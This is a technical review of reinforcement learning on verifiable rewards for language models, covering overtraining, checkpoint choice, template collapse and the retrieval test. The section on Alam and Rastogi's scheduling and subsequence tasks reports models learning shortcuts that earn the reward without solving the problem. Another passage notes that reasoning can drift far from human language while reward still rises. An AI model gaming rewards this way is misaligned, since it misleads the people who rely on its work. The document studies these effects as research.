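Training on a single problem is the most extreme way to keep the format fixed. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues used only a problem about the wind pressure on a sail. They filled each batch with 128 copies of it and sampled eight rollouts per copy, so the model produced 1,024 answers at every step. It was answering almost all of them correctly before step 100, yet its average on six mathematics tests rose by another 3.4 points by step 1,540. After about 1,400 steps, its answers to the sail problem mixed correct working with gibberish in several languages, but it still wrote normally on the test questions and solved 74% of MATH500.

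The model kept learning even though a group of rollouts that are all correct gives GRPO nothing to reinforce. Wang and colleagues also added a small entropy bonus, which encourages the model to vary its wording. Without the bonus, scores barely improved after about step 150, so the late gains seem to depend on keeping the outputs varied.

Much of the early gain had little to do with the training problem. Wang and colleagues found that the entropy bonus alone, with no reward for correct answers, raised MATH500 from 36.0% to 63.4%. They think part of the improvement from training on single problems came from the model learning to present its answers properly, as did a similar part of the improvement from training on larger sets. Gains in the first few hundred steps are therefore poor evidence about reasoning, though better presentation is a less convincing explanation for gains that arrive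 a thousand steps later.

For comparison, they trained the same model on 1,209 varied mathematics problems. Its test scores stopped improving after about 1,000 steps and then started to drop. Its score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 48.0% to 42.2%, whereas the scores of the models trained on one problem rose to 52.0% and 55.8%. Variety does not explain the drop, because training on 7,500 problems from the MATH benchmark raised the score to 51.6%.

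These results strongly suggest that repeating one fixed problem does not always damage a model. They are less informative about a change of answer format, because the sail problem and the mathematics tests require the same kind of final answer, whereas Countdown requires a different kind of answer from a logic grid.

### How long training can lose solvable problems

A model can lose abilities during long training even when the problems are varied. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* explains this by distinguishing how reliably a model solves a problem from whether it can solve it at all. If the chance of success on one attempt is p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

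1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose one of eight rollouts is correct, which suggests that p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is about 1/8. The chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is then 1 − (7/8)^256, which is practically 1. More training on this problem can make single attempts more reliable, but it can't meaningfully raise the chance of solving the problem within 256 attempts. It can also make the model's most common kinds of solution more frequent and reduce rarer ones that other problems may need.

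The researchers tested their Qwen model on 976 problems from three harder benchmarks during its 20 passes over the MATH training problems. Before training, the model solved 711 of them at least once in 256 attempts. After the last pass, it failed all 256 attempts on 152 of those 711. It also solved some problems it hadn't solved before training, but the number of these rose to 70 after two passes and then fell to 38 by the end. Some of the changes must be luck, since a model that succeeds once in 256 attempts could easily fail the next 256. But 32 of the lost problems had at least five successes before training. If training had changed nothing, five successes spread randomly across the attempts before and after it would all fall in the first set only about 3% of the time.

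An experiment also supports this explanation. When the researchers updated the model only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed, the number of problems it could solve in 256 attempts rose above its starting level on the harder benchmarks. Updating only on problems it could already solve tended to lower that number, and the drop tended to be larger when the model solved those problems more reliably. The data and format were the same, so the difference must have come from the choice of which problems to reinforce.

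The MATH problems cover seven areas of mathematics, so losses of this kind can occur without a rigid problem template. But overtraining does not fully explain the Countdown result, because the model trained on MATH lost its rarer solutions and kept its usual ones. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, the share of problems it solved within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6% on two of the harder benchmarks, while its single-attempt accuracy stayed between 37% and 38%. Single-attempt accuracy on Countdown could collapse in the same way only if training on logic grids strengthened a way of reasoning that usually fails on Countdown, which is possible but untested.

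### Choosing which checkpoint to keep

The simplest remedy for a score that rises and then falls is to keep a checkpoint from before the fall. This means testing on another task during training, because scores on the training task may give no warning. Here is an invented example:

| Training step | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training puzzle (%) | 50 | 62 | 70 | 75 | 78 | 80 |
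| Other task (%) | 40 | 46 | 49 | 45 | 38 | 33 |

Training on the puzzle lowered the score on the other task by seven points at the final checkpoint but raised it by nine at the best one. A researcher could therefore report a loss or a gain, depending on the checkpoint, and be right about the model tested. Anyone who picks the checkpoint by its score on the puzzle, as Sarangi and Salam did with their training datasets, will choose step 500.

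The best score is also partly luck. Suppose training has no effect on the other task, so the true accuracy stays at 40%, and the researcher tests ten checkpoints on 200 new questions each. Each score will typically be off by about 3.5 points, and the highest of the ten will average about 45%. A flat curve will then look like a rise followed by a fall. Using the same questions every time reduces this effect but does not remove it. The solution is to choose the checkpoint with one set of questions and report its score on a separate set.

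Wang and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the highest average score on the same six mathematics tests that they used to measure success. They also stopped runs early when performance had dropped significantly, which makes declines late in training harder to see. Their gains are far too large to be luck, but small differences between their models may not be meaningful.

Stopping early helps with overtraining. In a version of the overtraining experiment that gave correct answers less weight, 20 passes raised single-attempt accuracy on the OlympiadBench mathematics test from 28.5% to 38.5%, but lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts from 78.5% to 73.7%. Stopping after five passes kept most of the gain and avoided most of the loss, with scores of 36.3% and 77.4%.

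Choosing an earlier checkpoint helps less when scores on other tasks start to decline immediately. In Hu and colleagues' run, the model had its best average in other domains before any training. A developer could at best settle for a compromise such as step 400, which had most of the gain in mathematics and a little over half of the eventual loss elsewhere. A developer also has to decide in advance which other tasks matter, since the best checkpoint for Countdown may not be the best for programming.

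### What the timing of a fall can rule out

A curve of a score over training shows when the score starts to fall, which can rule out some explanations. A decline during the first pass through the data cannot be due to repeated problems. If scores on the training task are still rising, the model has not broken down altogether. A model that gets worse only after mastering its training problems is more likely to be overtrained than one that gets worse from the start.

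The timing of a change in scores on other tasks cannot identify its cause, because the possible causes all grow together. With each training step, the model has produced more answers in the same format, moved further from its starting point and become more likely to repeat its most common solutions. A curve from a single run would look the same whichever of these was the cause.

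## Why a repeated format can enter the model's updates

Researchers can test theories of how a fixed format could lower scores on other tasks. Lu and colleagues offer the most explicit one. They train models on mathematics problems in many templates instead of one, and each template combines a prompt wrapper with a reward for following its format.

### Shared and template-specific updates

Each training step moves the model's parameters along a gradient, a long list of numbers that gives the direction in which to change each parameter to raise the reward. Let G_k be the average gradient when every problem appears in template k. Lu and colleagues split it into two parts:

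G_k = G_shared + ξ_k

G_shared is the part that improves mathematical reasoning whatever the template, and ξ_k is the part that comes from template k's wording, output structure and format reward. A model that trains on one template follows the same ξ at every step, so its effect accumulates. If each problem instead gets one of K templates at random, the average update is

G_shared + (ξ_1 + … + ξ_K) / K

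and the template-specific parts partly cancel if they point in different directions.

Suppose the shared part of each update has size 1, and the template-specific parts each have size 2 and are independent of one another. With one template, 100 equal steps would move the model 100 units in the shared direction and 200 in the template's own direction. Lu and colleagues used 13 templates for two of their models. The average of 13 template-specific parts has size 2/√13, or about 0.55, so 100 steps would move the model 100 units in the shared direction and 55 in the template-specific one. The template-specific movement would keep growing with more steps, because the same 13 templates recur. Only more templates would reduce it. With 35, the number Lu and colleagues used for their third model, it would be 34 units after 100 steps.

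This calculation assumes that the template-specific parts are independent. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, the checker always takes the final answer from a box, so averaging would not reduce a habit tied to the box. Suppose each template-specific part consists of a piece of size 1 that all templates share and an independent piece of size 1.73, for a combined size that is still 2. Averaging over 13 templates leaves the shared piece at 1 and reduces the independent piece to 0.48, for a total of 1.11. Adding more templates could not bring the total below 1. For the same reason, putting logic grids in 13 different prompt wrappers could not remove a habit that comes from the logic grids themselves.

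Any set of gradients can be split into their average and deviations that cancel by definition, so the equation is not evidence in itself. The claim that needs evidence is that the average improves reasoning and the deviations mostly do not. Lu and colleagues call complete cancellation an "idealized case" and argue that averaging helps as long as the template-specific parts are less aligned than the shared ones. They did not measure gradients to check this, and rely instead on the finding that models trained on many templates were more accurate and collapsed later. Such measurements are feasible. *BPPO* (2026) compared the gradients of pairs of answers and found that two correct answers to the same problem had much more similar gradients than answers to different problems. One could make the same comparison for a single problem in two templates.

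### What cancels within a group of answers

GRPO largely avoids reinforcing a prompt wrapper's tags, even when every correct rollout contains them. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) point out in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* that the advantages in a group add up to zero, so any part of the gradient that all the rollouts share cancels out. In the earlier Countdown example, six rollouts had an advantage of +0.58 and two had −1.73. If all eight begin with the same tag and have equal weight, the six raise the tag's probability by the same total amount as the two lower it.

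A fixed format can therefore affect the updates only through differences between rollouts. Early in training, only some rollouts may follow the format. Later, some ways of reasoning may succeed more often than others on problems in that format. On logic grids, for instance, rollouts that eliminate options systematically may do better than rollouts that guess an arrangement and test it. The update then makes elimination more likely, and the reward does not confine this change to logic grids.

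The angle between two parameter changes does not reliably predict how they affect behaviour. Zhu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on mathematics, science, logic and programming, then compared how the parameters had changed. The changes were almost exactly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about 0.00001, where 1 would mean the same direction. Training on one task still raised scores on the other three by 2.3 points on average, although to a first approximation it should have had no effect on them. Training on logic, for example, raised the science score from 34.9% to 41.0%. Even a direct measurement of Lu and colleagues' gradients would therefore not show whether a template-specific part did harm elsewhere.

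### Shortcuts that earn the same reward

A format-specific habit can develop through a shortcut, a rule that often gives the right answer without solving the problem. Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, looked for shortcuts in two tasks that have known solution methods. In activity scheduling, the model must choose as many non-overlapping activities as possible from a timetable. The standard method is to sort the activities by finishing time and take each one that starts after the last chosen one ends. In the other task, the model must find the longest increasing subsequence of a list. For 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, it is 335, 452, 606, so the answer is its length, 3.

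Alam and Rastogi trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on lists of some lengths and tested it on lists of other lengths. Each problem had only one best solution, so they could check both the number the model gave and the items it chose.

| Task | Reward | Correct number (%) | Correct items (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | Before training | 24 | 0.4 |
| Scheduling | For the number | 68 | 34 |
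| Scheduling | For the items | 74 | 72 |
| Subsequence | For the number | 58 | 8 |
| Subsequence | For the items | 63 | 42 |

*Share of test problems for which the most common of 256 answers was correct.*

In the subsequence task, Alam and Rastogi rewarded a model for giving the correct number, and after a few updates it stopped writing out its reasoning. It usually gave the correct number but rarely found the right items. The answers are small whole numbers, so a crude rule such as giving larger answers for longer lists would often earn the reward. In the scheduling task, the same kind of reward also improved the choice of items, so rewarding the final answer does not always lead to a shortcut.

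Alam and Rastogi also tried to predict the model's answers to the subsequence task from simple features of the list, such as its length and how often the next number is larger. These features explained none of the variation in the original model's answers, but 74–87% after training. They interpret this as a sign that training had strengthened simple rules of thumb. But some of the features come from patience sorting, a correct method for this task, so they would also predict the answers of a model that solved every problem properly. The gap between correct numbers and correct items is better evidence that the model relies on rules of thumb.

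Rewarding one step of the right method can also reduce accuracy. When Alam and Rastogi rewarded the model only for sorting the activities correctly, it began to give the whole sorted list as its schedule, and accuracy fell to nearly zero. The model recovered if they switched to rewarding the correct number after 10 updates, but if they switched after 30, it did not recover even on its training problems. This was probably because almost every rollout was wrong by then, so GRPO had almost no differences in reward to learn from.

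These experiments used the same format in training and testing, so they are not direct evidence of template overfitting. But a fixed problem template makes a shortcut more likely to last, because a rule that works for one problem often works for all the others. Sarangi and Salam's model apparently learned such a shortcut from templated stories.

### Losing the habit of backtracking

*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* examines how a model's reasoning changes during training on puzzles. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on four kinds of grid puzzle, with no mathematics. The model could not solve any of the puzzles at first, so they had it imitate correct solutions from a DeepSeek model before reinforcement learning. For that stage they used GSPO, a relative of GRPO that weighs whole answers instead of single tokens.

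To track the reasoning, they cut each solution into passages of about 80 to 250 tokens and used a small classifier to assign each passage one of nine types. These included computing, checking, hypothesising (making a tentative claim to test it) and backtracking (rejecting an approach and returning to an earlier point). They trained the classifier on 35,000 passages labelled by language models, and it scored 0.80 out of 1 for agreement with those models on new passages.

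The table gives results on OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 difficult mathematics problems. The last row shows results for a modified reward that the researchers designed as a remedy.

| Stage | Hypothesising | Backtracking | Longest run | Solved in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.02 | 0.00 | 1.4 | 16% |
| After imitation | 2.02 | 0.41 | 3.2 | 23% |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.59 | 0.08 | 6.6 | 29% |
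| With a novelty bonus | 1.20 | 0.41 | 4.1 | 36% |

*The first two columns are average passages per solution. The longest run is the average length of the longest unbroken series of setting up, computing and checking.*

The model learned by imitation to hypothesise and backtrack, but during reinforcement learning both behaviours fell by 95–98% on the training puzzles within 20 steps. The researchers suggest that once the model usually picks the right approach to a puzzle, trying alternatives rarely changes the outcome, so training makes this less common. In hard mathematics, the first approach is more often wrong.

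Their remedy gives a correct solution extra reward for being unusual. A frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning computes the probability of each token, and the novelty score uses only the 100 least probable ones. An average over all tokens would hardly differ between solutions, because each runs to about 25,000 tokens and most are predictable. The reward rises or falls by at most 0.2, depending on how the score compares with those of other correct solutions to the same puzzle. Wrong solutions get no bonus, so the model cannot earn it by writing nonsense.

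The drop in backtracking is large, but the evidence that it matters for mathematics is weaker. Ordinary reinforcement learning helped overall, raising the share of problems solved from 23% to 29%. The bonus raised it by another seven points, but that gain is the net result of the model with the bonus solving 16 problems that the model without it missed, and missing 9 that the other solved. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 23% of the time. The researchers also chose the checkpoint for the model with the bonus by its mathematics score. On the 16 problems that only this model solved, just 3 of its 24 successful attempts had hypothesising and backtracking close together, so most of the successes came about in some other way.

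The study used four kinds of puzzle, so it did not test a single fixed format either. But it suggests that training on logic grids may have lowered Li and colleagues' Countdown score by making the model backtrack less, even though it could still do the arithmetic. Running a classifier like this one on Countdown solutions from before and after the training would test the idea.

### A hypothesis about early gains and later losses

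These mechanisms could explain why a score on another task might rise and then fall. At first, successful rollouts may differ from unsuccessful ones mostly in habits that help on any task, such as finishing the answer, presenting it readably and checking the arithmetic. Once nearly all rollouts have these habits, the remaining differences may mostly be in methods and shortcuts that work only in the training format. This is a hypothesis, and the experiments above do not establish that a model learns in this order.

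The specific habits do not even have to come later. It is enough for the general gains to run out while the specific losses continue. As an invented example, let the score on another task after t steps be

40 + 12 × (1 − e^(−t/50)) − 0.03t

The second term is the benefit of general habits, which levels off at 12 points, and the third is a steady loss from format-specific habits. The score rises from 40 to about 47 after 100 steps, returns to 40 after 400, and drops to 34 after 600, although the training has not changed.

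Without the second term, the score would fall steadily, as in Hu and colleagues' run. Without the third, it would keep rising, as in the run that Wang and colleagues did with one problem. Since the hypothesis can fit almost any curve, it needs other tests. It makes at least four predictions:

1. Putting the same problems in many formats should reduce the later loss and leave most of the early gain.
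2. The loss should be greatest on tasks that need habits the training format discourages.
3. A skill that seems to have disappeared should partly return when the task appears in the training format.
4. New problems in the same format should not prevent the loss.

Training on narrow data can also harm mainly the trained domain. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) gave models random rewards unrelated to correctness. With only 100 mathematics problems, an OLMo model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 86% to about 32%, while its scores on general knowledge and instruction following fell by only two or three points. With 10,000 varied prompts, all three scores collapsed. Random rewards are very different from RLVR, where performance on the training task normally improves, but the result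 is a reason not to assume that narrow data must harm other skills more than broad data does.

### Forgetting without a change of data

Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, offer a different explanation for gains that later disappear. GRPO learns from problems that produce a mix of correct and incorrect rollouts. Even with a fixed dataset, which problems do so changes as the model improves, and so do the solutions that GRPO reinforces. The model in effect trains on a sequence of different datasets, and later updates can overwrite what it learned earlier.

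To measure this, Shen and colleagues record the highest success rate the model has reached so far on each test problem. The attained gain is the average rise from the starting rate to that peak, and the unrecovered loss is the average drop from the peak to the current rate. The overall improvement is the gain minus the loss. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, the attained gain was 28.2 points and the unrecovered loss was 17.5, so accuracy rose by only 10.7 points. Luck raises the measured peaks, which inflates both figures by the same amount and leaves their difference unchanged.

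To isolate the effect of order, they then collected the successful solutions from a reinforcement learning run and trained two fresh copies of the model to imitate them, one in the original order and one in random order. The original order led to a greater unrecovered loss in all six combinations of model and task. For a Llama model on programming, the loss was 12.4 points in the original order and 4.3 in random order. Both copies trained on the same texts, so a fixed format cannot explain the gap.

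Shen and colleagues also tried replay, continuing to train on correct solutions from earlier in the run. In the Qwen example, replay cut the unrecovered loss from 17.5 to 4.5 points and raised final accuracy from 34.4% to 41.3%. It reduced the loss in seven of eight settings. The exception was a puzzle on which the model had stopped learning early under ordinary training. Replay still raised accuracy on that puzzle, from 31.8% to 58.6%.

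All these tests used the same kind of problem as the training, so they do not show that overwriting would lower a Countdown score after training on logic grids. Replaying old logic-grid solutions could help distinguish the two explanations. Replay adds no new format, so it should do little to protect the Countdown score if the format caused the fall. If replay did protect the score, overwriting would be the more likely cause, although replay might also help by preserving a greater variety of reasoning.

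### What a penalty for drift should do

Many RLVR methods subtract a penalty from the reward when the model moves away from its starting point. The usual measure of drift is the KL divergence. For each answer y that the model now gives, one takes the logarithm of its current probability π(y) divided by its starting probability π₀(y), then averages over answers. Training maximises

average reward − β × average of log(π(y) / π₀(y))

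where β sets the strength of the penalty.

If the hypothesis about early gains and later losses is right, this penalty should help only partly. It applies to all changes in the model's answers, so it should slow general improvements as well as format-specific habits. In the invented formula, a penalty that halved the speed of both would move the peak from about step 100 to step 200 without raising it. The penalty also normally measures drift on the training problems, so it may miss a change that appears only on Countdown.

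A KL penalty counts even pure improvement as drift. Suppose a model goes from solving a problem 30% of the time to 90%, with the same mix of solutions among its correct answers and the same mix of errors among its wrong ones. The KL divergence of the new model from the old is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.7), or about 0.79. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates this change in accuracy from changes in the mix of correct answers and in the mix of wrong ones, and proposes penalising only changes in the mix of correct answers. This should help preserve alternative methods while letting the model become more accurate, and the paper reports a better balance between new and old skills than with the usual penalty.

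Direct tests of the usual penalty mostly fit the prediction that it helps only partly. When Lu and colleagues trained on a single template and raised β from 0.001 to 0.04, the model collapsed later but was much less accurate. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports a similar trade-off for models that learn to find paths. Without a penalty, the model overfitted to the new training examples and kept forgetting older ones, while a strong penalty stopped it from learning new ones. A small β of 0.0001 gave the best balance. When Shen and colleagues made the updates larger, replay reliably prevented collapse but a penalty did not. The puzzle study also used a weak penalty throughout, yet hypothesising and backtracking nearly vanished on the training puzzles.

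Some of the variation may come from how researchers calculate the penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) found that some common ways of estimating it bias the parameter updates, and that models trained without this bias did better on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

When a penalty on drift partly reduces the harm, the cause could be either the repeated format or ordinary forgetting, because the penalty should help with both. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that a model's KL divergence from the original model on a new task predicted how much it forgot, whether it was trained by reinforcement or by imitation. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary the number of formats as well as the penalty. If a model trained on one format and a model trained on many drifted equally far, but the first lost more on other tasks, the amount of drift could not explain the difference.

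## Measuring whether the reasoning still depends on the problem

A template can also appear in the model's output. In the puzzle Sokoban, for example, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and cannot pull them back. An agent whose reasoning depends on the problem might mention that the box on this board is two squares left of its target, with a wall above it. An agent using templated reasoning might plan to get behind the box, push it towards the target and stay out of the corners. That plan suits every board, and a model can phrase it in hundreds of ways.

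Training can leave such reasoning in place because the reward usually depends only on the outcome. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) proves that when only the final answer earns a reward, the expected reward can keep rising while the reasoning drifts arbitrarily far from human language. The proof shows only that this drift is possible, so researchers still have to measure what happens to the reasoning in practice.

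In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) measured this dependence in models they trained on seven tasks, most of which take several turns. The tasks included Sokoban, online shopping, Countdown and FrozenLake, where the agent must cross a slippery grid without falling into a hole. The researchers report that the reasoning on any one problem often stayed varied but depended less and less on which problem it was, which they call template collapse.

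### Two sources of variety

Researchers usually monitor reasoning during training by its entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the model's text is, which they calculate separately for each problem from its rollouts. High entropy means the model responds in many ways to the same problem, but it does not indicate whether the model would respond differently to another one.

Let X be the problem and Z the reasoning text. A standard identity from information theory splits the total variety of the reasoning into two parts:

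H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X)

H(Z) is the variety across all the reasoning texts. H(Z|X) is the variety that remains once we know the problem, and entropy monitoring tracks this quantity. I(X;Z), the mutual information, is the variety that comes from differences between problems. It is high if one can tell from a text which problem it was written for.

Suppose there are two equally common problems, and the model has four equally likely reasoning texts for each, with none shared between them. Picking one of eight equally likely texts takes 3 bits of information and picking one of four takes 2, so H(Z) is 3, H(Z|X) is 2, and their difference, I(X;Z), is 1. Now suppose the model uses the same four texts for both problems. H(Z|X) is still 2, so entropy monitoring would show no change, but H(Z) has dropped to 2 and I(X;Z) to zero.

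Collapse can also be partial. Wang, Gui and colleagues prove that if a model replaces a share α of its reasoning with texts from a shared pool, the mutual information falls to at most 1 − α times its earlier value.

A fall in entropy isn't necessarily a bad sign either. A model that has settled on one good solution for each problem has low entropy but high mutual information.

### The retrieval test

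Calculating the mutual information exactly is impractical for long texts, so Wang, Gui and colleagues estimate it with a retrieval test. They take a batch of P problems and the reasoning texts that the model wrote for them. For each text, they calculate the probability that the model would write it given each of the P problems. The retrieval accuracy is the share of texts for which the original problem gives the highest probability. The test reuses the rollouts from training and doesn't need a second model.

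Suppose a batch contains three Countdown problems. The model must make 94 from 4, 6 and 25 in problem A, 33 from 3, 5 and 6 in problem B, and 20 from 2, 7 and 11 in problem C. In its reasoning for A, the model multiplies 4 by 25 and subtracts 6. For B, it adds 5 and 6 and multiplies the sum by 3. For C, it writes only that it will try combinations until one reaches the target.

| Reasoning written for | Given A | Given B | Given C | Best fit |
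|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12.0 | −31.0 | −33.0 | A |
| B | −30.0 | −14.0 | −29.0 | B |
| C | −15.0 | −15.3 | −15.2 | A |

*Natural logarithm of the probability of each text. Higher numbers, closer to zero, mean a better fit.*

Two of the three texts fit their own problem best, so the retrieval accuracy is 67%. If the reasoning did not depend on the problem at all, the expected accuracy would be 1/P, where P is the number of problems, or 33% here. With 64 problems this chance level is 1.56%, but *RAGEN-2* used eight problems per batch in its main runs, so its chance level was 12.5%.

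Retrieval accuracy is the same for a narrow miss and a wide one. A second version of the measure distinguishes them by dividing a text's probability given its own problem by its average probability over all problems in the batch, then taking the logarithm. The result is 1.10 for the texts written for A and B, the highest possible value with three problems (log 3), and −0.04 for the one written for C. The researchers also divide by the text's length, and in some variants they rescale the result by how much the scores vary within the batch.

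Both versions show whether a text can be matched to its problem, but a match doesn't establish that the model reasoned about the problem. A model that copied the numbers and then followed the same steps every time would pass easily. In later turns, the agent's context also includes its own earlier reasoning, which could make a text easy to match for reasons unrelated to the board. A low score can also be harmless if several boards call for the same moves. A stricter test would be to give the model the reasoning from a different problem and check whether its answer changes.

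### How well the measure tracked success

In the Sokoban runs without a remedy, retrieval accuracy fell well before the success rate did, while entropy rose sharply. A developer who watched only entropy and success would have had no warning. Agents still followed the required format almost perfectly in runs where retrieval accuracy was low, so a format check would not have caught the problem either.

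Wang, Gui and colleagues then compared runs with different training settings. Their measure had a rank correlation of up to +0.39 with task success, while the entropy measures had correlations of −0.11 to −0.14. The +0.39 correlation is modest, since differences in the measure account for about 15% (0.39²) of the variation in how the runs ranked, and it comes from the best of several variants. Some of the runs used a remedy that tends to raise both the measure and the success rate, which may explain part of the correlation.

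In individual runs, retrieval accuracy is only loosely related to success rate. In one comparison of training methods on Sokoban, the method with the highest success rate, 45%, had a retrieval accuracy of only 36%. Another method had the highest retrieval accuracy, 91%, but a success rate of 16%, and its performance later collapsed. Low retrieval accuracy is therefore a reason to read the model's reasoning, but not enough to conclude that the model has got worse.

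Shorter reasoning does not distinguish collapse from healthy training. The researchers offer it as a further sign of collapse, but reasoning became shorter in all eight settings they examined, including a Sokoban run with their own remedy.

The rise in entropy may have a separate cause. In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, Li, Im and Li (2026) found that agents' entropy repeatedly rises sharply and then falls during training. They attribute this to the network representing an agent's correct and incorrect attempts similarly, so that an update that makes a failed attempt less probable also makes good ones less probable, and the model's choices become more random. During these episodes, agents on a simulated shopping site more often chose product features that the page did not offer. That resembles reasoning that ignores the input, but they did not measure input dependence, so it is unclear whether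 the two groups observed the same thing.

### Why the reasoning might stop depending on the problem

*RAGEN-2* starts its explanation with problems whose rollouts all earn similar rewards. If all sixteen attempts at a Sokoban board fail in the same number of moves, the reward has no effect on the update. The update then comes only from regularisation, the terms in the training objective that do not depend on the reward. These are the penalty for drifting from the starting model and a bonus for entropy. They apply to every problem alike, so *RAGEN-2* argues that they gradually reduce the differences between the model's responses to different problems.

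When the advantage is the reward minus the group's average, the size of the reward's contribution to the update for problem x is at most

C × √Var(R|x)

where Var(R|x) is the variance of the rewards for that problem and C depends on how sensitive the model's outputs are to its parameters. Wang, Gui and colleagues sorted problems by this variance and measured both contributions. The part from the reward grew with the variance, while the part from regularisation stayed about the same.

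Problems with little variance can come to get most of the training weight as the model improves. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* reports that in its 20-pass run, the share of training weight on problems with at least seven of eight rollouts correct rose from 16.0% to 64.3%.

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, a problem with little reward variance can produce a large update that is mostly noise.

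In a more direct test, the researchers trained four Sokoban models. They ranked the problems by reward variance at every step and trained each model on a different quarter of the ranking.

| Problems used | Success (%) | Dependence on the problem | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest variance | 21.1 | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 19.5 | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third quarter | 10.7 | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest variance | 11.0 | 0.73 | 1.87 |

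The reasoning depended steadily less on the problem as the variance fell, while entropy was almost as high in the bottom quarter as in the top one. This is good evidence that low-variance problems harm the reasoning, but weaker evidence that regularisation causes the harm, because all four runs used the same amount of regularisation.

Other results make it doubtful that regularisation is the cause. The drift penalty pulls the model towards its starting point, where its reasoning still depended on the problem, and Wang, Gui and colleagues prove that a model kept close enough to that point must keep a similar level of dependence. In their training curves, the measure stayed stable in runs with stronger regularisation but not in the ordinary run. The entropy bonus is a more plausible cause, since it encourages variety within each problem without encouraging differences between problems, but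 in the same curves the measure also stayed stable with entropy regularisation. Training with both terms removed would show whether either is necessary for the loss of dependence.

A fixed data format is another possible cause, but *RAGEN-2* does not test it. The researchers varied the algorithm, the model, the choice of problems and the randomness of the environment. They also trained one model on Sokoban and FrozenLake with either text or images as input, but for that comparison they report only success rates, not whether the reasoning depended on the problem. Their results could mean that template-specific updates build up over training, but they are equally compatible with collapse in any format. One could train on the same Sokoban boards in several notations and see whether retrieval accuracy falls more slowly than with one notation.

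### Keeping the problems with varied rewards

If low-variance problems cause the harm, leaving them out should help. At each step, Wang, Gui and colleagues rank the problems by reward variance and keep the highest until they have, for example, 90% of the batch's total variance. If four problems have variances of 6, 3, 0.8 and 0.2, the total is 10 and the first two are enough. *DAPO* had already dropped problems whose rollouts all got the same result, and this filter also drops those whose rewards vary only slightly. The steps also took 26–41% less time because each one trained on fewer problems.

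| Task | PPO | DAPO | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 12.9 (+16.0) | 16.2 (+5.1) | 12.1 (+9.0) | 12.1 (−0.4) |
| FrozenLake | 67.0 (+10.9) | 66.8 (+2.1) | 70.9 (−3.0) | 23.2 (+0.6) |
| Mathematics | 92.6 (+0.6) | 90.8 (+2.8) | 91.2 (+1.2) | 91.2 (+1.4) |
| Countdown | 97.9 (0.0) | 95.7 (+1.6) | 95.7 (+2.2) | 96.5 (+1.4) |

*Best success rate during training without the filter, in percent, with the change from filtering in brackets. All models are Qwen2.5-3B.*

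The filter usually helped, and most of the gain came from Sokoban and FrozenLake. The size of the gain is uncertain, since other comparisons in the paper show improvements of 3 to 20 points on Sokoban with the same model. The filter made almost no difference with Dr. GRPO, where one would expect it to be most useful. This variant does not divide by the standard deviation, so it most closely matches the assumption behind the formula above.

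The loss on FrozenLake under GRPO could be chance, though a run with different batch sizes lost 5.0 points. Wang, Gui and colleagues point out that all the problems in that run had similar reward variances, so the filter discarded data without a good basis for selection. In the two Sokoban runs they used for comparison, the variances differed much more and the filter helped. Three runs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer can check the spread of variances on a single batch before training.

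The filter also depends on rewards varying because the agent's plans differ. When the researchers varied how random the agent's moves were in FrozenLake, the filter had a clear advantage with up to half of the moves random, but not at 80% or 100%. With that much randomness, sixteen identical plans can earn different rewards by luck, so high variance no longer identifies problems that the model can learn from.

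Success can rise without the reasoning becoming more dependent on the problem. When the researchers kept every Sokoban problem but trained only on the half of the rollouts with the highest and lowest rewards, success rose from 12.9% to 16.8% while their measure of dependence fell from 0.83 to 0.20. Filtering may help partly because it concentrates updates on problems from which the model can still learn, regardless of how the reasoning changes.

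### Fewer ways of reasoning about each problem

*Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite pattern, in which reasoning becomes less varied within each problem. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model on mathematics for 200 steps, about six passes through the data. At each checkpoint, they sampled 32 answers to each of 300 training problems. Answers to the same problem became more alike in wording, meaning and logic throughout the run.

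To see what the model was repeating, they looked for three-word sequences that appeared in at least half of its answers to a problem. Stock phrases and restatements of the question became somewhat more common, but repeated steps of algebra and logic increased much faster. By the end, the answers to most problems fell into two to four groups, each with similar reasoning.

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, used a solver to list every valid solution to each Countdown problem, then counted how many of them a 3-billion-parameter model found in 320 attempts. Between steps 50 and 275 of PPO training, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, but the share of valid solutions found dropped from 33.7% to 11.1%. The loss of variety was concentrated in the first arithmetic step. When Zhou and Li supplied the first number and operation, the model's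 success along routes it now rarely took rose from 1.8% to 21.2%, so it could still complete many of the solutions it had mostly stopped starting.

The same method could help explain why Li and colleagues' instruct model scored lower on Countdown after logic-grid training. If giving the model the first step restored much of its score, the training would have changed how it begins a problem more than its ability to finish one.

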